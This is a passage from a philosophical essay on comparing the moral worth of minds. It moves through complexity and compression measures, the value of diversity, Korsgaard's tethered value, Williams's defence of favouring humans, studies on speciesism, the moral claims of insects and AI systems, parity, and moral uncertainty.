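Suppose a student who knows nothing about chess studies the third string. At first she can only guess, so she needs a million bits to record the answers. Later she can predict 90% of them, so she needs only about 0.47 bits per answer, or 469,000 bits in all. If it takes 50,000 bits to describe what she has learned, the new total is 519,000 bits and she has saved 481,000. She saves nothing on the coin tosses, however long she studies them, and nothing on the zeros, because she could already describe those briefly.

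| | Zeros | Coin tosses | Chess answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy, from counting digits (bits) | 0 | about 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Kolmogorov complexity (bits) | about 100 | about 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Logical depth (steps) | about a million | about a million | perhaps 10<sup>40</sup> or more |
| Effective complexity (bits) | about 100 | about 100 | at most 10,000 |
| Compression progress for the student (bits saved) | 0 | 0 | 481,000 |

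Noise gets a top score on both entropy and Kolmogorov complexity, so neither could measure worth on its own. The other three measures at least rank the chess answers first.

### What nobody can compute

No program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every string. If we find a 400,000-bit program that prints a string, we know the string's complexity is at most 400,000 bits. To show that it is no lower, we would have to rule out every shorter program. Some of those will still be running whenever we check, and there is no general method for telling which will eventually stop. Logical depth and effective complexity have the same problem because their definitions rely on Kolmogorov complexity.

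Researchers use stand-ins instead. The size of the file after ordinary compression, plus the length of the program that unpacks it, gives an upper limit. Researchers can also look for the shortest program that prints the string within a fixed number of steps, or train a neural network to predict the data and add up the bits needed to correct its errors.

These stand-ins can fail badly. A file compressor contains no information about chess, so it probably couldn't shorten the third string and would give it the same score as the coin tosses. Scoring brains by compressing recordings of their activity would have the same problem, because the compressor would treat any structure it couldn't detect as noise.

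An observer also has to decide what to study before knowing how much there is to learn. Herrmann and Schmidhuber, in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, find that past progress can be a good guide to future progress, but only if it is recent. Suppose the last breakthrough came from a model with a complexity of *m* bits, and the search has since reached models of *t* bits without finding another. The chance of a further breakthrough is then roughly 2<sup>−(*t* − *m*)</sup>, so each extra bit without success about halves it.

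This result assumes that the world produces strings as if by typing digits or programs at random. If strings that a program can produce quickly are also more likely, the expected further progress is close to zero. The proof also involves running times that no physical computer could reach, so the two researchers ran every program up to a certain length in three very simple computing systems, about 2.4 billion programs in all, for up to 100,000 steps each. In all three systems, recent progress was a sign of further progress. They suspect that studying some things, such as living organisms and the weather, continues to yield progress for much longer than their theory predicts.

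### Interesting to whom

The student's 481,000 bits measure how much the chess answers helped her. A grandmaster who already knew everything she learned would save no bits, and neither would a baby, who couldn't begin to learn from the answers. Herrmann and Schmidhuber say that interestingness isn't necessarily a property of an object alone, since it depends on how the object's structure relates to what the observer already knows.

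They describe three possibilities when an observer meets something new. It may be noise to that observer, it may contain a pattern of its own, or it may fit together with what the observer already knows, so that each helps to explain the other. The Rosetta Stone, for example, carries a rather dry decree about a king, but it fascinated scholars who had other Egyptian inscriptions they couldn't read.

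If interest depends on compression progress, an observer loses interest in television static because it learns nothing from it, whereas an observer that found everything unpredictable interesting would keep watching. But interest also fades once there is nothing left to learn. If a person's worth were her interestingness to others, a woman would be worth less to her husband after forty years of marriage than when they met, because he had come to know her. An observer who knew everything would find nobody interesting, so appealing to one wouldn't solve the problem.

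We could instead score a mind by its own progress. A baby discovering that objects still exist when she can't see them would do very well, perhaps better than a professor. But a man with dementia, who is losing what he once understood, would have a negative score. Learning may be good for the baby and forgetting bad for the man, but we can't tell from either how much their pain matters.

Herrmann and Schmidhuber want self-improving AI systems to be able to choose what to learn from. They are not trying to measure moral worth. They point out that people and machines may learn from very different things, so even two excellent judges of what is worth studying might disagree.

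### Brain, behaviour, experience or products

Before we can apply any of these measures to a mind, we have to decide what to turn into a string. It could be a record of the person's brain, actions, experiences or creations. A woman who is conscious but completely paralysed may have a healthy brain and a rich inner life, although she does and makes almost nothing that anyone can see.

A complete description of a brain would contain a lot of noise. Describing the position of every molecule in a bowl of soup would take far more bits than describing how a brain's neurons connect, so a measure of value based on complexity would have to leave out whatever doesn't matter to the mind. Deciding what to leave out requires a theory of what matters, which we had hoped to get from the measure itself.

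Measuring value by the complexity of behaviour has a different problem. A man who makes every decision by rolling dice is much harder to predict than a woman who keeps her promises. But reliability is part of being a good moral agent, and it makes a person's conduct easier to compress.

What a person makes depends heavily on luck. A composer whose manuscripts burned may have had as fine a mind as one whose work survived. A language model can write more stories in a day than any novelist writes in a lifetime, whether or not it experiences anything.

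Experience seems the best candidate, and Livermore (2024), in *Valuing Diversity*, suggests how we might measure its variety. He imagines a many-dimensional space containing every possible experience, so that a life is a distribution over that space. We could then measure how far apart two lives are by how little we can learn about one from the other. He thinks at least some of these comparisons are easy. Two horses have more similar experiences than a horse and a cat, and a horse and a cat have more similar ones than a horse and an octopus.

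Livermore measures a group's diversity with an index borrowed from the economist Martin Weitzman. We start with any member and repeatedly add the remaining member closest to one we already have, noting that distance each time. The group's diversity is the sum of these distances. Suppose, for illustration, that any two ants are 1 unit apart and that a chimpanzee is 10 units from every ant. Three ants then have a diversity of 2 (1 + 1), and two ants and a chimpanzee have a diversity of 11 (1 + 10).

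Nobody knows how to measure these distances for real experiences. Even if we could, the index would score groups rather than individuals. The same chimpanzee, living the same life, adds 10 units to a group of ants and almost nothing to a group of very similar chimpanzees.

Livermore imagines a medicine that can save either some members of a small group with a rare culture or the same number of people from a large, uniform group. Valuing diversity gives us a reason to save the people with the rare culture. He allows that the principle of equal respect for people may override that reason. If it doesn't, a person's claim to the medicine grows stronger as others who share her culture die.

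### A dull saint and a fascinating tyrant

Suppose a woman has spent forty years looking after her disabled brother. She eats the same breakfast every day, takes the same walk and seldom reads. A tyrant writes verse in three languages, outwits his generals and spends years planning a campaign to starve a rebellious province. His life is more varied than hers, and historians will learn much more from studying him.

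Hurka's measure also favours the tyrant if we apply it to their plans alone, because it depends on the form of a goal and not its content. The tyrant's campaign involves thousands of people and hundreds of smaller goals that all serve one purpose, but a vaccination campaign might have the same structure.

Nozick considered a similar objection, that a concentration camp can be highly organised. He replied that this organisation gives the camp no intrinsic value, because the camp's purpose is to destroy organic unity. His conclusion is right, but the reason is doubtful. The prisoners' suffering is bad whether or not it makes them less unified, and a jailer who tortured people without damaging the structure of their minds would still be doing something terrible.

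A more modest view is that interestingness is one good among several. The tyrant's life might then be more interesting than the carer's but much less virtuous. This view is plausible, but we can't use it to rank the two lives until we know how to weigh interestingness against virtue. It also gives us no reason to treat the tyrant's toothache before the carer's. Many people would rather read his biography than hers, but that concerns his value to readers.

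### Exact copies

A program that prints a string needs only a few more bits to print it twice. Two identical minds are therefore hardly more complex than one. If complexity measured worth, destroying one would be a trivial loss. But if every copy counts as a separate subject, the destroyed mind would lose as much as a unique one would.

We might still prefer variety when we decide which minds to create. Livermore imagines a society sending out ships to found colonies of about a million people each. It can build many more ships if every colony starts from clones of the same million embryos. All the colonists would have lives worth living, so the plan with clones produces more total welfare. Livermore thinks the greater variety of experience gives us some reason to choose the plan with fewer colonies and different people in each.

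He removes the most obvious practical reasons for choosing variety by asking us to assume that the larger number of colonies makes up for any greater risk that all of them fail in the same way, and that the colonists don't mind having near-duplicates elsewhere. People who still prefer the varied colonies seem to value variety itself. But they may not have set the practical reasons aside completely, since in real life a population of clones would be dangerously vulnerable to disease.

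How much variety there is depends on what we count. Imagine a world where three people each have a musical year, a sporting year and a religious year. In a second world, one person has three musical years, another three sporting years and the third three religious years. Both worlds contain the same nine years of experience, but the second has more variety if we count whole lives, because each person's life is different. Livermore prefers to count whole lives, because it is hard to say where one experience ends and the next begins.

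The idea that variety can matter more than the quality of each part is old. Thomas Aquinas held that although an angel is better than a stone, a universe containing angels and other things is better than one containing only angels. In *On the Intrinsic Value of Diversity*, Baum and Owe (2024) point out that philosophers have since studied the value of diversity mostly in nature and in attributes such as race and gender. They use thought experiments to investigate diversity in general. Even if Aquinas was right about which universe to create, it doesn't follow that someone may destroy an angel to make room for a stone.

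### Complex systems that feel nothing

Organic unity and logical depth can both be high in things without experiences. *Intrinsic Value, Organic Unity and Environmental Philosophy* treats this as an advantage and uses degree of organic unity to explain how ecosystems, populations and species could have intrinsic value. On this view, it might be wrong to destroy a forest even if nothing in it could suffer and nobody would ever miss it.

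G. E. Moore held a similar view about beauty. He imagined two worlds that nobody would ever see, one extremely beautiful and one as ugly as possible, and thought we would have a reason to prefer the beautiful one. Livermore disagrees because he thinks a world matters morally only through the experiences in it, which would make neither of Moore's worlds better than the other.

Suppose a fire breaks out in a building that contains a hen and the only copy of the chess answers, which took a computer billions of years to produce. If nobody would ever read the answers, they are like the books in the sealed library, and it is hard to see why the computation should count for more than the hen. Someone could reply that complexity matters only in beings that feel, but they would then have to explain what complexity adds, as they would for moral agency and culture.

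### A world made interesting by suffering

Adding up welfare seems to commit us to what Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, that a world of people with excellent lives is worse than a much larger one in which everyone's life is barely worth living. Parfit pictured the larger world as one of Muzak and potatoes. The author of an online essay from 2026 argues that this picture repels us mainly because it is boring, and describes four worlds to separate interestingness from average welfare:

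| | High average welfare | Average welfare just above zero |
|---|---|---|
| Boring | The Pod: 100,000 monks in permanent bliss | Muzak and Potatoes: trillions of almost identical lives |
| Interesting | Pala: the small, healthy and cultured society of Aldous Huxley's novel *Island* | Galactic Westeros: trillions of people, with great art and politics but also war and slavery |

On one view, most people would rather Galactic Westeros existed than the Pod, even if they wouldn't want to live there. This may be true, but the two worlds differ in several ways. Westeros has far more people, more variety and more suffering, so someone could prefer it just for its size. A better test would compare Westeros with a world that has the same population and history, except that the slaves are machines that feel nothing. Both worlds would look equally interesting from outside. Nearly everyone would prefer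 the one with the machines, which suggests that the suffering itself adds nothing we value.

Livermore also suspects that we confuse poor lives with monotonous ones when we think about the Repugnant Conclusion. He compares 100,000 people who have excellent, varied lives with a larger population whose lives are just as varied but barely worth living. He doesn't find it obviously repugnant to prefer the larger population. The variety in his comparison doesn't require anyone to be a slave.

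Livermore counts variety only among good experiences and treats all suffering as equally bad, whether it is common or rare. He does this because, if every rare experience added value, a world in which someone suffered in a completely original way might be better than one in which the same person had a good but ordinary life. His view can still favour a world in which one person is worse off and nobody is better off, if people's experiences are varied enough.

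The essay argues that interestingness doesn't justify the suffering in our world, because someone in a torture chamber wants to get out and would gladly be bored. It also raises the worry that some enjoy the interest while others suffer, as when factory-farmed animals suffer so that people can have a more varied diet.

More controversially, the author suggests that even pointless suffering may be necessary, because without it we couldn't distinguish suffering that has a point. But we could draw that distinction from history or fiction. For example, we can read about past plagues to understand how the suffering they caused differs from that of a hard day's training.

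The author includes an objection that ChatGPT wrote in the style of the late philosopher Daniel Dennett. According to the objection, the author mistakes a fact about human psychology for a feature of the universe. On this view, "interesting" may be only a name for what curious and easily bored creatures like, including novelty, stories, play and competition for status. The objection also includes a warning against treating the victims of history as material for a drama. The author accepts most of this. ChatGPT's text isn't evidence of what Dennett would have said, but that doesn't affect the strength of the argument.

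The objection doesn't prove that interestingness has no value, since pleasure also depends on psychology. But pleasure is good for whoever feels it, whereas an interesting war may benefit only those who watch it or read about it later. The monks in the Pod aren't bored. If their world seems dull to us, we may have a reason to read about a different one, but hardly a reason to want slaves in theirs.

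## Whether minds can be compared from a neutral standpoint

A world can seem dull to someone reading about it while the people who live there are content. Anyone who calls it dull, or says that a human matters more than a hen, is judging from a standpoint that the inhabitants or the hen may not share. Some philosophers doubt there is any standpoint from which such a ranking could be true.

### More important to whom

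Korsgaard begins *Fellow Creatures* (2018) by asking to whom humans are supposed to be more important. We may be more important to ourselves than squirrels are, but a squirrel presumably has the opposite priorities. Korsgaard, in *Animal Selves and the Good*, argues roughly as follows:

1. Nothing can be important without being important to someone.
2. So humans could be more important absolutely only if they were more important from every creature's point of view, including the points of view of the other animals.
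3. From a hen's point of view, our good doesn't matter more than her own.
4. So humans aren't more important absolutely.

The book's first chapter, *Are People More Important than the Other Animals?*, calls the claim of superior human importance "not so much false as (nearly) incoherent". Korsgaard includes "nearly" because if human good were the purpose of the world, and everything in some way strove towards it, our good might be best even from the hen's point of view. She thinks hardly anything else could make the claim plausible. When she presented these ideas in 2007, the philosopher Linda Zagzebski asked whether it would make a difference if humans were more important to God. Korsgaard answers that this wouldn't be enough without a further theory connecting God's point of view with absolute importance.

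Korsgaard calls this view of value "tethered", because nothing can be good apart from a creature it is good for. Something can still be good absolutely, and not just as a matter of opinion, if everyone who can think about value has reason to want it for the creature concerned. She believes this is true of what is good for any animal. But Korsgaard (2022) explains in *Précis of Fellow Creatures* that we have no point of view from which to rank the creatures themselves.

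In *On the Value of People and Animals*, Korsgaard finds Kant more consistent than people who say that animals matter a little. Kant denied that animals matter for their own sake at all. If we disagree with him, we have to give animals the kind of value he called dignity. Korsgaard argues that nobody can have more dignity than anyone else, because it isn't a comparative value.

Korsgaard holds that everything important is important to someone, and she accepts that, as a consequence, if two scenarios contain entirely different creatures, neither can be better than the other. Joe Saunders, who reviewed the book, imagines a world containing only one blobfish and finds it implausible that our world is no better. His example may only show that we like variety. A harder case for Korsgaard is a choice between creating a million people who will live in agony and creating a different million who will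 be happy. She can say that the first world is bad for everyone in it and the second is good for everyone in it. Most people would add that the second world is therefore better, but on her view she can't.

### Ranking harms across standpoints

Even if Korsgaard is right that value is tethered, we may still be able to compare harms. Suppose a vet has one dose of painkiller and two patients, a hen with a broken wing and a horse with a slight bruise. Each injury is bad for the animal that has it, but the vet can judge that the hen is in more pain without having to believe that the hen is important to the universe. Similarly, one woman can be older than another even though each has only her own age.

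Korsgaard accepts some comparisons of this kind. She thinks some animals have more unified selves than others, and that some things may be both better and worse for those with more unified selves. A woman who remembers one operation and dreads the next may suffer in a way that a fish can't. Korsgaard suggests that this explains why we prefer to save humans in an emergency, but that it doesn't make humans more important.

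Korsgaard rejects adding up goods that belong to different creatures. If a man gives up a small pleasure today for a bigger one tomorrow, he gets something in return. If he gives it up so that a stranger can have a bigger one, nobody is compensated, because the man only loses and the stranger made no sacrifice. So Korsgaard could agree that the hen's pain is worse for the hen than the horse's is for the horse. But she couldn't say that treating the hen leads to a better outcome, which many people would give as the vet's reason for doing it.

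Death is harder to compare than pain. Thomas Nagel, reviewing the book in The New York Review of Books, quotes Korsgaard's remark that there is "something imponderable about these comparisons". A rabbit may not care about her life as much as a person does, but her life contains everything that can be good or bad for her, except perhaps the lives of her offspring. If, to use invented numbers, a person who dies loses 1,000 units of welfare and a rabbit loses 2, the person loses 500 times as much, but both lose all the welfare they could have had.

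How bad death is for a creature must depend on the amount of life it loses as well as the share. If only the share mattered, death would be as bad for a man of 95 as for a child of five, since each loses all the life still ahead, and hardly anyone believes that. The difficulty doesn't arise for a toothache, which doesn't take everything away from anyone.

The vet's example supports comparisons of welfare, which are all a unitarian needs. Shelly Kagan also has to explain why a person's pain should count for more than an equal pain in a mouse. He could say that moral status concerns the strength of our reasons to help, and that these reasons don't depend on what the universe cares about. Korsgaard could reply that if the pain is just as bad for the mouse, it is hard to see why we would have stronger reasons to help the person.

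### Whether moral superiority comes in degrees

Ball and Sachs (2019), in *Scepticism about moral superiority*, raise a different doubt. One thing is superior to another only if it has more of some quality, as when one car accelerates faster or is cheaper than another. For a human to be morally superior to a dog, there would have to be a moral quality that comes in degrees and determines how we must and may treat whoever has it. They think it is far from clear that such a quality exists.

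One candidate for a neutral standpoint comes from an older theory, the Great Chain of Being, which ranked everything in nature from the lowest creatures up to God. We could understand a creature's place in the chain as how much God loves it. But even people who believe in God would need a further reason to think that God loves creatures in proportion to their intelligence.

If we instead define moral superiority by what it permits, so that humans are superior to dogs if humans may kill dogs, we can't use superiority to explain why the killing is permissible. Someone who argues that we may kill dogs because we are cleverer still has to say how a fact about intelligence leads to a conclusion about what is right.

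Kagan would offer status as the missing quality, and he supports it with examples and his argument from distribution. That is a reasonable way to answer Ball and Sachs, since physicists also accept some quantities because of what they explain. But physicists can usually detect a quantity through several independent effects. Our only evidence for moral status is our judgements about how to treat people and animals, so if those judgements are biased, we have no other evidence that could reveal the bias.

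A ranking might be possible without any such quality. In *Are All Species Equal?*, Schmidtz discusses James Anderson's argument that comparing a pig with Socrates means comparing it with "swine-plus", a being that has everything a pig has and more. If so, Socrates ranks higher even if we can't say whether reasoning is worth more than rooting for food. Likewise, a basket of apples and pears is worth more than the same basket without the pears, even if we don't know the price of pears.

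Humans don't have everything a pig has. A pig's sense of smell is much better than ours, and we would need to know what that is worth to the pig before we could ignore it. The extra things humans have also include guilt and cruelty, so having more isn't always an advantage.

### Williams's human prejudice

Korsgaard argues that we can't rank ourselves above other animals because there is no neutral standpoint from which to do so. Bernard Williams also thought there was no such standpoint, but he didn't think we need one to favour humans. *A Sensible Speciesism?* (Grau, 2016) explains and defends Williams's essay "The Human Prejudice", which argues that human beings "matter more to us". On this view, we may give someone special consideration because she is human, without believing that humanity has any cosmic importance.

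Williams argued that critics of this preference for humans cannot justify their own values any better. Suppose a philosopher says that rationality or moral agency is what matters, whoever has it. We can ask why those qualities matter rather than, for example, the astonishing abilities of insects. If the philosopher answers that they matter to us, then being human matters to us too. If the philosopher answers that they are simply better, he or she seems to imagine that the universe is "cheering on" these qualities.

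Another possible judge is an ideal observer who takes in everyone's suffering impartially. Williams thought such a being would experience an unendurable nightmare and want to destroy the planet. This is a reason not to try to feel all the world's pain at once, but the observer could presumably feel the world's joys too. Impartiality also doesn't require feeling either one, since a judge can compare two people's injuries fairly without feeling their pain.

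Williams's choice between "it matters to us" and "it matters to the universe" also leaves out a third possibility, which is that a hen's pain matters to the hen. We can recognise this without supposing that anything matters to the universe, and it gives us a starting point that isn't just another human preference. Williams could reply that the hen's pain moves us only because we are creatures who sympathise. That may explain how we come to care, but it doesn't make the pain any less bad for her.

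Williams's reason for resisting aliens who want to exterminate us was loyalty to our species, which he compared to the loyalty of people who defend their culture against someone who wants to absorb it. He suspected people who value only qualities such as rationality might feel obliged to help the aliens. We could also resist the aliens without any view about who is worth more. Schmidtz points out that a soldier who kills an enemy to save his own life needn't think the enemy is an inferior form of life.

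### The comparison with racism

In 2009 Singer replied to Williams that if we may favour humans because they are our own kind, the same reasoning would permit racism. A racist could say that he favours white people for the same reason, without claiming that they are cleverer or that the universe prefers them.

Williams had said that racism and favouring humans work differently. Racists usually either discriminate without explaining themselves or invent reasons, such as false claims about intelligence. People who favour humans say so openly, and "it's a human being" seems to work as a reason on its own. The bioethicist Julian Savulescu objected that this difference is an accident, because racists could stop making excuses and treat race as a basic reason too.

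Grau answers that Williams was describing how these attitudes have worked, not how they must work, and that an accidental fact about us may still be deep. Grau is right about what Williams meant, but his reply doesn't answer the charge. A racist who gave up his false theories and said only "they're my people" would be more honest but have no better right to turn away a black patient.

A more promising answer is to look at what loyalty permits. Most of us think a man may give money to his own town's hospital even if another town's hospital needs it more, but not that he may dump his rubbish in the other town. If loyalty to humans works like this, it might allow us to save a human from drowning before a dog, but not to harm the dog for our convenience. Nagel similarly says that partiality in emergencies is "a far cry" from routinely killing animals for the pleasure of eating them.

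Grau would probably welcome such a limit. He finds the moral arguments for vegetarianism compelling and those against factory farming utterly convincing. He claims only that being human can matter morally, and he allows that an animal could sometimes have a status equal to a human's or higher. He doesn't try to say when being human should count or how much. That makes his view easier to accept, but the charity can't use it to decide how to divide its money.

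The comparison with racism still has some force even if we accept the limit. A rescuer who always chose the white swimmer when he could save only one would harm nobody directly, but we would still condemn him. So Williams's defenders need a reason why we may favour our own species in a rescue but not our own race. If their reason is that the drowning human has more to lose than the dog, whereas the two swimmers have the same amount at stake, then the human's greater loss justifies the choice without any appeal to loyalty.

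### How strongly people favour humans

Psychologists have tested whether people favour humans for their mental abilities or for their species. In 2022, Lucius Caviola and colleagues reported six studies with a total of 2,217 participants. They described some animals as having mental capacities equal to or more advanced than those of the humans competing with them for help. In some studies they described a particular individual this way, and in another they described what was normal for the species. Most participants still put the humans first.

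When everything else was equal, participants gave more weight to individuals with higher mental capacities, so part of the usual preference for humans probably comes from a belief that humans have richer minds. But participants thought capacity mattered more for animals than for humans.

Caviola and colleagues also distinguished two beliefs that might explain why people favour their own species. Many participants thought that members of every species should put their own kind first. This is close to Williams's idea of loyalty, and it implies that his aliens would be right to side with one another. Some participants instead considered humans superior in an absolute sense, a belief Korsgaard finds nearly incoherent.

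Children seem to have a weaker preference for humans over animals. In *Children Prioritize Humans Over Animals Less Than Adults Do*, the psychologist Matti Wilks and colleagues found that children often chose to save several dogs over one human. The children valued pigs less than dogs, but most still chose ten pigs over one human, whereas almost all the adults chose the human. The researchers concluded that the belief that humans matter much more than animals appears late and that we probably learn it from other people.

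This weakens the idea that favouring humans is a fixed part of human nature, but it doesn't show that the children are right. Children also learn late that they should keep a promise even when it is inconvenient, and a six-year-old may not realise how many people will grieve for a dead stranger. Still, if we learned to favour humans from people who benefit from it, we have a reason to look for support for the preference beyond how strongly we feel it.

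### Ten million ants and a neighbour

Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2026), in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, ask what would follow if we took some common principles seriously. Their essay reviews three recent books on the moral claims of animals and machines, by Jonathan Birch, Jeff Sebo and Webb Keane. They combine a moral principle with a scientific claim in two ways:

| | Moral principle | Scientific claim |
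|---|---|---|
| Insects | We owe each being concern in proportion to its capacity for good and bad experiences. | Many insects have at least a millionth of the average human's capacity. |
| AI systems | Beings that can consciously deliberate about what to do at least as well as humans deserve at least equal rights. | AI systems will be able to do this in the near future. |

They think all four claims are reasonable enough to take seriously, though none is certain. Utilitarians often accept something like the first moral principle, and many Kantians and contract theorists accept something like the second.

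There are about 10<sup>19</sup> insects. If each has a millionth of a human's capacity, together they have the capacity of 10<sup>19</sup> × 10<sup>−6</sup> = 10<sup>13</sup> humans. With roughly 8 billion people alive, that is about 1,250 times the capacity of humanity.

| One insect's capacity, compared with a human's | Equivalent number of humans | Compared with humanity |
|---|---|---|
| A millionth | 10 trillion | 1,250 times |
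| A millionth, with a 10% chance that insects feel anything | 1 trillion | 125 times |
| About one part in 1.25 billion | 8 billion | equal |
| A trillionth | 10 million | about 1/800 |

So the result doesn't depend on insects having vivid feelings. Rethink Priorities' median welfare range for black soldier flies was 0.013, which is 13,000 times the figure in the first row.

One could avoid the conclusion by denying that insects feel anything, but one would have to be extremely confident, because even a one in a thousand chance that they feel something would leave them slightly ahead in the first row. It is easier to challenge an assumption that the two claims leave unstated, that the concerns we owe to separate insects add up. Tom Regan and Korsgaard both reject this kind of addition, but this means they can't appeal to numbers when a fire threatens a thousand people in one building and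 one person in another.

We also can't decide what to do from a large total alone. Birch proposes letting panels of citizens decide which precautions to take for beings that may be sentient. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong note that if species were represented on such a panel in proportion to their numbers, their degree of sentience and their chance of being sentient, insects would have about a hundred representatives for every human one. They ask why that panel shouldn't raze London, given how many insects die there every year. But the insects might die just as often in whatever replaced London, and we don't know whether a typical insect has a life worth living. Sebo gives practical reasons of this kind for not rushing to put insects first, though he accepts in principle that we should choose a population of ants over humans if the ants would have more pleasure in total.

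Practical reasons don't settle the choice in simple cases. Suppose that a runaway trolley will either kill your neighbour or destroy a colony of ten million ants. If each ant has a millionth of a person's capacity, the colony has as much capacity as ten people. The ants would probably lose less by dying than ten people would, because they have less time left to live, but the principle doesn't guarantee that the neighbour should be saved.

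### Special, but not for long

One argument for putting the neighbour first is that humans have more sophisticated minds. Unlike ants, we can make plans, take responsibility and understand moral reasons. This gives us a reason to favour the neighbour over insects, but it also strengthens the case for favouring AI systems, which might one day do all these things better than we do. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong call it "suspiciously self-serving" to claim that humans are just above the threshold that ranks us over every other animal, and that no higher threshold could rank a machine over us.

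Rawls's idea of a minimum shared by all persons could prevent machines from having a higher status than humans. But they would still have rights equal to ours, and there might be far more of them. If ten billion such machines wanted electricity that humans needed for heating, equal rights wouldn't guarantee that we got it.

Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong agree that if principles like these are true, humanity should lose much of its priority, but they disagree about what to conclude. One is tempted to accept that humans don't deserve the priority we usually get, while the other would rather change any principle with that result. In a preprint of the essay (Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong 2025), they had said that they took no stand on the matter.

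Logic can't settle this for them. Two people can agree that if the principle is true, the ants come first, yet one can accept the principle and put the ants first, while the other insists on saving the neighbour and rejects the principle. Each has to decide which belief is more secure. Someone who is 70% sure of the principle and 95% sure that we should save the neighbour can't consistently hold both beliefs, and has good reason to give up the principle.

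But we may be too confident about the neighbour. Sebo thinks our moral faculties are outdated, and Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong ask whether they might mislead us about insects, just as intuitions about thrown rocks would mislead us about light falling into a black hole. They also note that in the 1970s American doctors often operated on babies without anaesthetic, partly because many doubted that babies felt pain. That was mainly a factual mistake, which better science could correct, but no similar discovery would tell us whether ten million ants should outweigh a neighbour whose feelings we already understand.

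To correct for our bias, Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong imagine a visitor from space who knows our science and ethical theories and has to balance everyone's interests. The visitor wouldn't favour humans for being human, but that wouldn't make the visitor neutral between ethical theories. A visitor who used the principle about sentience might side with the insects, while one who used the principle about deliberation might side with the machines.

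### Incomparability and parity

When measures disagree, we may suspect that the things being measured can't be compared. Schmidtz describes this as one way to resist the claim that all species are equal. We might say that humans and other living things have different kinds of value, so that they are neither equal nor ranked one above the other.

The view that the moral worth of different species can't be compared is plausible for a human and a redwood, but harder to believe in general. Schmidtz himself thinks it is about as clear as anything can be that a mouse is not the moral equal of a chimpanzee, and he asks which we would save from drowning. If nothing could be compared across species, a doctor testing a drug would have no reason to use mice rather than chimpanzees, so at most some comparisons fail.

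The philosopher Ruth Chang argued in 2002 that two things can be comparable even if neither is better and they aren't equal. She calls such things "on a par". Suppose we compare a good human life with a good whale life and can't say that either is better. If they were equal, adding one pleasant afternoon to the whale's life would make it better than the human's. But most of us still couldn't say that it was, so the two lives weren't equal.

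The two lives could still be incomparable. To show that they aren't, Chang would have us start with a whale that spends its whole life in pain. Its life is clearly worse than the good human life. We then improve it a little at a time until it becomes the good whale life. Chang thinks a small improvement of one kind can't turn two things we could compare into two we can't. If she is right, we can compare the good whale life with the human one, and the only relation left is parity.

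Critics can reply that small steps often add up to a difference in kind, as when a man goes bald even though losing any single hair never seems to make him bald. Perhaps the lives gradually become less comparable, or perhaps one is slightly better and we can't tell which.

For the charity, parity would mean a range of acceptable exchange rates rather than one correct rate. Helping one person might be on a par with moving 12 hens out of cages, and also with moving 50, but worse than moving 10,000. A range would remain even if we knew everything about how hens feel, whereas the wide interval around Rethink Priorities' estimates should shrink as scientists learn more about hens. The director could choose any rate within the range, though she should probably keep to it rather than change it whenever it suited her.

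### Weighing the theories themselves

The director may instead believe that one theory is right but not know which. William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord discuss this problem in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020). One approach is to treat theories as a gambler treats horses. If she gives theory *i* a probability of *p*<sub>*i*</sub>, and that theory gives an action *A* the value *V*<sub>*i*</sub>(*A*), the expected value of the action is

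*E*(*A*) = Σ *p*<sub>*i*</sub> *V*<sub>*i*</sub>(*A*).

The formula works only if a unit of value means the same in every theory. Suppose the director thinks there is a 50% chance that a hen's worst hour is as bad as a human's and a 50% chance that it is 1/400 as bad. If she counts the human's hour as 1 in both theories, the hen's hour has an expected badness of about 0.5, and two hens outweigh one human. If she counts the hen's hour as 1 in both, the human's hour is either 1 or 400, with an average of 200.5, so it takes 201 hens to outweigh one human. The same beliefs give answers that differ by a factor of about 100.

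In a dispute about what hens feel, it seems reasonable to fix the human's hour, because we know from experience what human pain is like and are mostly uncertain about the hen. It is less clear what to fix in a moral dispute. Kagan and a unitarian may agree about how much a person and a mouse each feel but disagree about their status. With the earlier numbers, Kagan gives a person a status of 1 and a mouse 0.05, but he could express the same ratio as 20 and 1. The first version makes the mouse count for less than unitarians think, while the second makes the person count for more. Kagan's theory needs only the ratio, so it doesn't determine which version is right.

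We could stretch or shrink each theory's values until all the theories have the same spread. But the spread depends on which options we include. If the list includes saving every insect on Earth, a theory that values insects will have a very large spread. After we shrink its values to match the others, one insect counts for almost nothing. Adding an option that no charity could carry out would therefore change how the director should spend her money.

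Some theories don't fit into the sum. If we represent Kant's dignity by an infinite value, even the slightest belief in his theory will make it outweigh every other theory. If we leave dignity out because Kant gives it no number, we ignore a theory that many people find more plausible than the rest. Korsgaard's view would be just as hard to include, since she often denies that either of two outcomes is better, which is different from saying that they are equally good.

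Some people would rather rely on caution than on expected values. In Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong's example of the difference, paying 10 units to avoid a 1% chance of losing 500 is cautious, because the expected loss is only 5. But a preference for caution doesn't settle which mistake to guard against. If fish may feel pain when a net crushes them, caution could mean banning the net to protect the fish, or waiting for better evidence to protect the people who fish for a living.
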